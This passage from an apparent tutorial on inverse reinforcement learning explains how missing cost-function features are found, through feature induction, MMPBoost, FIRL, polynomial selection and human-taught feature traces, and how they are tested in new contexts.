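2. For each candidate, compute how much it would raise the average log-likelihood if only its own weight could change. This is the candidate's **gain**.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain.
4. Refit all the weights and go back to step 2.

In terms of costs, the gain of a candidate ψ with recorded average ψ̂ is:

gain(ψ) = max over w of ( −wψ̂ − log E_p[ e^(−wψ) ] )

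For driving, the learner computes the logarithm within each context and averages the results, because the driver can't change the context. At w = 0 the bracket is zero and its slope equals the candidate feature's residual, as in the zero-weight test. The bracket is largest at the weight where the candidate's average under the model equals its recorded average.

In the school example, the driver goes fast on 10% of trips near schools, while the speed-only model does so on 50%. Adding "speed near a school" with a weight of 2.197 brings the model down to 10% there, for a gain of 0.184 per trip. "Speed in rain" has a gain of only 0.002, so the algorithm adds the school feature. After refitting, the improvement is 0.368, twice the gain, because the weight on speed in general can now change too, which corrects the model's behaviour on open roads. For this reason, Della Pietra and colleagues warn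 that the gain is only an estimate of the improvement. The gain is quick to compute, since one set of random samples from the model is enough to estimate it for thousands of candidates.

The candidates are simple features and products of a simple feature with one already in the model. This keeps the list short but can miss a combination whose parts have no effect on their own. Suppose a driver goes slowly near schools by day and on open roads at night, and fast otherwise. If the four situations are equally common, "speed near a school" and "speed at night" both have zero gain. The algorithm may therefore add neither and never try "speed near a school at night", although the three features together would explain every choice.

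Della Pietra and colleagues tested the method on the spelling of English words. The first feature it added was the presence of a lower-case letter, which made a string about seven times as likely as the same string without one. At that stage the model generated strings such as "xevo" and "rawzyb". With 1,000 features it generated "homes", "thing" and "reloverated".

They also point out that a model with one feature per training example can fit the examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. This failure doesn't show up in the gain, which is calculated from the same examples and is never negative. After refitting, a useless feature raises the total log-likelihood by about half a unit on average, or 0.005 per trip with 100 trips. "Speed in rain" raises it by no more than that. The best of 1,000 independent useless candidates would typically raise it by about 0.06 per trip, and could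 be mistaken for a useful feature.

### Learning a feature from the planner's mistakes

Feature induction needs a list of candidates. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, train the new feature instead. Their method, MMPBoost, extends maximum margin planning. After fitting the current weights, the learner plans a loss-adjusted path for each demonstration. It labels the map cells on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1, then trains a classifier to predict the labels from each cell's measurements. The classifier's output on every cell of every map becomes a new feature, and the learner refits the weights. (LEARCH later used similar labels to change the cost directly.)

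A feature with high values on the plans and low values on the demonstrations has a large positive residual. Training the classifier therefore means searching the functions it can represent for one with a large residual.

The first test used paths that people had drawn on overhead images. The only inputs were the image's brightness, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. No weighted sum of these gave a useful cost, so ordinary maximum margin planning produced nearly uniform costs and planned straight paths. MMPBoost did much better on an image of a different area, and the first feature it built mostly detected roads. MMPBoost also outperformed a version of maximum margin planning that used extra features the researchers had designed for these images.

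In the second test, an operator drove a large robot over several kilometres of rough ground by remote control. Ratliff and colleagues cut the logs into 301 examples, each covering the 10 metres around the robot, and started from the features of the robot's existing system. Within a few rounds of boosting, the average loss fell clearly below that of the existing cost function, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. However, the paper reports this loss for the examples in the data set and mentions no separate test set, so the result is weaker evidence of performance on new terrain than the image test.

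### Logical combinations on the highway

MMPBoost can build a feature from any of its measurements, which is a problem when most of them are irrelevant. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called FIRL that also selects the relevant ones. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrator's actions optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current features can express.
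2. Fit a decision tree to that reward. Each leaf of the tree is a logical combination, such as "speed above 2 and in the right lane", and the leaves become the features for the next round.

Missing features are found by looking at the part of the reward that the demonstrations seem to require but the current features can't express. For example, if speed matters only in the right lane, a decision tree used to build the new feature has to split on both speed and lane, and it can leave out measurements that don't help.

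The experiment simulated a three-lane highway on which the car can drive at speeds from 1 to 4. The "lawful" demonstrator drives fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast except near police. Levine and colleagues tested every learned policy on a new stretch of highway. Feature distance in the table is the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature expectations.

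| Method | Lawful: actions mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 0.090 | 1.056 |
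| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL predicts individual actions only slightly better than maximum margin planning, but its feature distance is less than a third as large. On the new road, Abbeel and Ng's method, which was designed to match features, matches them barely better than random behaviour does.

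MMPBoost on its own did no better than the method it extends. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, and suggest that it also matters that the classifier uses only two paths at a time, while FIRL uses every state. They then started MMPBoost with a single relevant feature, which indicates a speed of 1. Its average speed then equalled the lawful demonstrator's exactly, but, as in the school problem, its speed was wrong in a particular context, since it sometimes drove fast in the right lane.

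The comparison favours FIRL, because its designers chose a task with many distracting features and a reward made of logical combinations. FIRL also assumes an optimal demonstrator, and when they later gave it imperfect demonstrations, it built an overly complex reward that made the mistakes look optimal. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) use a Bayesian method to search for logical combinations, and report high accuracy in predicting the behaviour of real taxi drivers from GPS records.

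### Selecting from polynomials

Logical combinations suit yes-or-no properties, but a robot's state usually consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) take as candidates every state variable and every product of two, including squares. With d variables, this gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 27 for six variables. Matching the averages of all the candidates matches the means, variances and covariances of the state. As in the earlier obstacle example, a car can match all of these and still drive into the middle of the track. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest higher powers as an extension.

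One method selects features before it learns any cost. In a maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's log probability is its reward plus a constant, so a feature that belongs in the reward should be related to the log probability. The learner estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations, then sums the logarithms of these estimates along each trajectory to approximate its log probability. It ranks candidate features by how strongly their totals along the trajectories are related to these sums, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and fits their weights by feature matching.

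This ranking takes little computation, but it doesn't distinguish states that are common because the demonstrator wants to be there from states that are common because the dynamics make them hard to avoid. It also scores each feature separately, so it can miss features that matter only in combination.

Baimukashev and colleagues used 100 or 200 demonstrations in each of three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm (the "acrobot") above a given height. The table gives the average true reward over 10 runs.

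| Features | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected automatically | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Only the automatic selection worked on all three tasks. On the cart task, using every candidate feature was far worse than using only the selected ones, even though the full set includes them. The researchers suspect that noise and chance correlations were the cause. The runs varied the starting state but not the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned costs would work for, say, a longer pole. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) extends automatic selection to control tasks with many more state variables.

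### Features taught by a person

All these methods infer the missing feature from behaviour that shows it only indirectly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks a person to demonstrate the feature directly. It does this when the person pushes it and it has low confidence in every cost it could use to explain the push. The person then gives several **feature traces**, which are movements from a state where the missing feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves the hand away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

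A neural network learns the feature φ from comparisons between pairs of states. The model of a comparison is:

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / ( e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′) )

Every earlier state in a trace should rank above every later one. Traces averaged 39 states, which gives 741 comparisons per trace and more than 7,000 for ten traces. These comparisons are far from independent, because neighbouring states are nearly the same. In the training data, the starts of all traces are also labelled as equal, as are the ends, which puts the traces on one scale. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and changes the weight according to the difference in feature totals between its plan and the corrected path.

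Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a maximum-entropy method that learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks with a robot arm, the true reward depended equally on one known feature and one missing feature. The network also received the known features. Both methods learned from up to ten examples, but the demonstrations contained more states than the traces did.

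The researchers measured the error of each learned reward on 10,000 states from the arm's whole range, many of them far from the training examples. The taught features gave a more accurate reward than the network at every amount of data. Their error kept falling with more traces, while the network's did not fall consistently. The taught features also produced better plans for 100 new pairs of start and goal positions.

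Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were worse than the researchers' but much closer in quality to those than to random features, and the resulting rewards still outperformed the network trained on expert demonstrations. But the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A person who corrects a robot at home has to work out which feature is missing, and may not know how to demonstrate something like comfort. The method also worked less well when the network's inputs included both positions and orientations, because it learned accidental correlations between them.

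*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching a reward from scratch, one feature at a time. But feature traces are not always the best use of a person's time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines several kinds of feedback on the task itself. With a simulated teacher, this approach outperformed the feature-trace method whenever at least one feature was missing, even though the feature-trace method received ten traces for each missing feature.

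### Suggestions from a language model

A language model could also suggest candidate features. Given a description of the data and the trips that the cost function explains worst, it could suggest "speed near a school when lessons start" and write the code to compute it. Because it would draw on general knowledge of what drivers care about, it would need no extra demonstrations and would not be limited to products of features already in the cost function.

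General knowledge may be wrong about a particular driver, so the suggestion still has to pass the zero-weight test. A language model can also produce hundreds of candidates in minutes, so a useless one is more likely to pass by chance. If the model had access to the recordings before making its suggestions, the test should use other trips. The code can compute the feature only if the data include the time of day and the positions of schools.

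### Does a neural network solve the problem?

A neural-network cost seems to make the search for missing features unnecessary, because the network can form its own combinations of the inputs. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presents such a network as an alternative to hand-picked weighted sums and to logical combinations, which can express only a limited set of rewards. If the inputs include speed and the presence of a school, a network can learn their product without anyone specifying it. MMPBoost's road detector shows how valuable such combinations can be.

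But a network can't recover a quantity that nobody measured. Suppose the inputs are speed and rain, and nothing in the data shows whether a school is nearby. The network then makes the same prediction for any two trips with the same inputs, however large it is. On the school and open-road trips, its average loss can't fall much below 0.69, while a cost function with the school feature reaches 0.33. The network might learn to recognise schools from camera images, but then the camera has measured them. If the inputs include only something that is often found near schools, such as a narrow road, the network will use that instead.

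A more flexible cost function also needs more data. As a rule of thumb, each weight fitted to N trips raises the expected loss on new trips by about 1/(2N), even if the feature is irrelevant. With 100 trips, 20 useless weights would lower the training loss by about 0.1 and raise the loss on new trips by about the same amount. The school feature improves the loss by 0.37, far more than the roughly 0.005 that one extra weight would be expected to add, so it is worth including.

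The rule doesn't apply directly to neural networks, since the training method also limits what they learn. Still, the network in Bobu and Wiggert's comparison had about 20,000 weights and was trained on at most ten demonstrations. They think it probably overfitted, and that more data might have fixed this but would have taken more human effort. They also note that a demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how to trade them off. A feature trace conveys only one feature, and it covers states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as those directly above the laptop.

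Flexibility also makes a missing feature harder to notice. In their earlier work on confidence, Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more expressive costs is more likely to find one that explains any single input fairly well, and to treat the rest as noise. A person may have to give many more inputs before the robot discovers that no single cost explains them all.

### Testing in new contexts

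Testing whether an added feature generalises requires contexts that were not used to choose the feature or fit its weight, not just new trips in the old contexts.

Suppose the 50 school trips in the recordings pass five schools, each on its own road. Someone adds five features, one for speed on each of those roads, instead of the single feature "speed near a school". The table shows the average loss on school trips, ignoring sampling error.

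| Added to the speed-only cost | Recorded trips | New trips past the same schools | Trips past a sixth school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Speed on each of the five roads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Speed near a school | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The five road features fit the recordings as well as the school feature does. At the sixth school, however, the model with the road features treats the road as open and goes fast 90% of the time, so it does worse than with no added feature. Holding back every trip past one school would reveal this problem, but holding back a random fifth of the trips would not, because all five schools would probably still be in the training data.

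Levine, Popović and Koltun found the same pattern in an experiment in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their method learns the reward as a smooth function of the features and weights each feature by its relevance, so that states differ in reward only if they differ in a relevant feature. It balances fitting the demonstrations against keeping this function simple, and doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal. On a simulated highway, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible, except within two car lengths of the police, where it never exceeded twice the speed of traffic.

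Levine and colleagues tested each learned reward on the highway where it was learned and on four new ones, and repeated the experiment eight times. On the original highways, the new method did only slightly better than FIRL and the linear maximum-entropy method when all three used yes-or-no features, but it did much better on the new highways. The rewards learned by the other two methods had produced reasonable behaviour on the original highways without depending on the right features. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums of features, and they expect the linear method to do about as well as theirs when someone already knows good features.

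The new contexts must also separate the missing feature from stand-ins for it. If the missing feature is "speed near a school", a stand-in such as "speed on a narrow road" will pass unless the test includes places where the two differ, such as a wide road with a school. If engineers try many features and keep the one that does best on the test contexts, they need new contexts to estimate how well it will work elsewhere, because the test contexts were used to select it.
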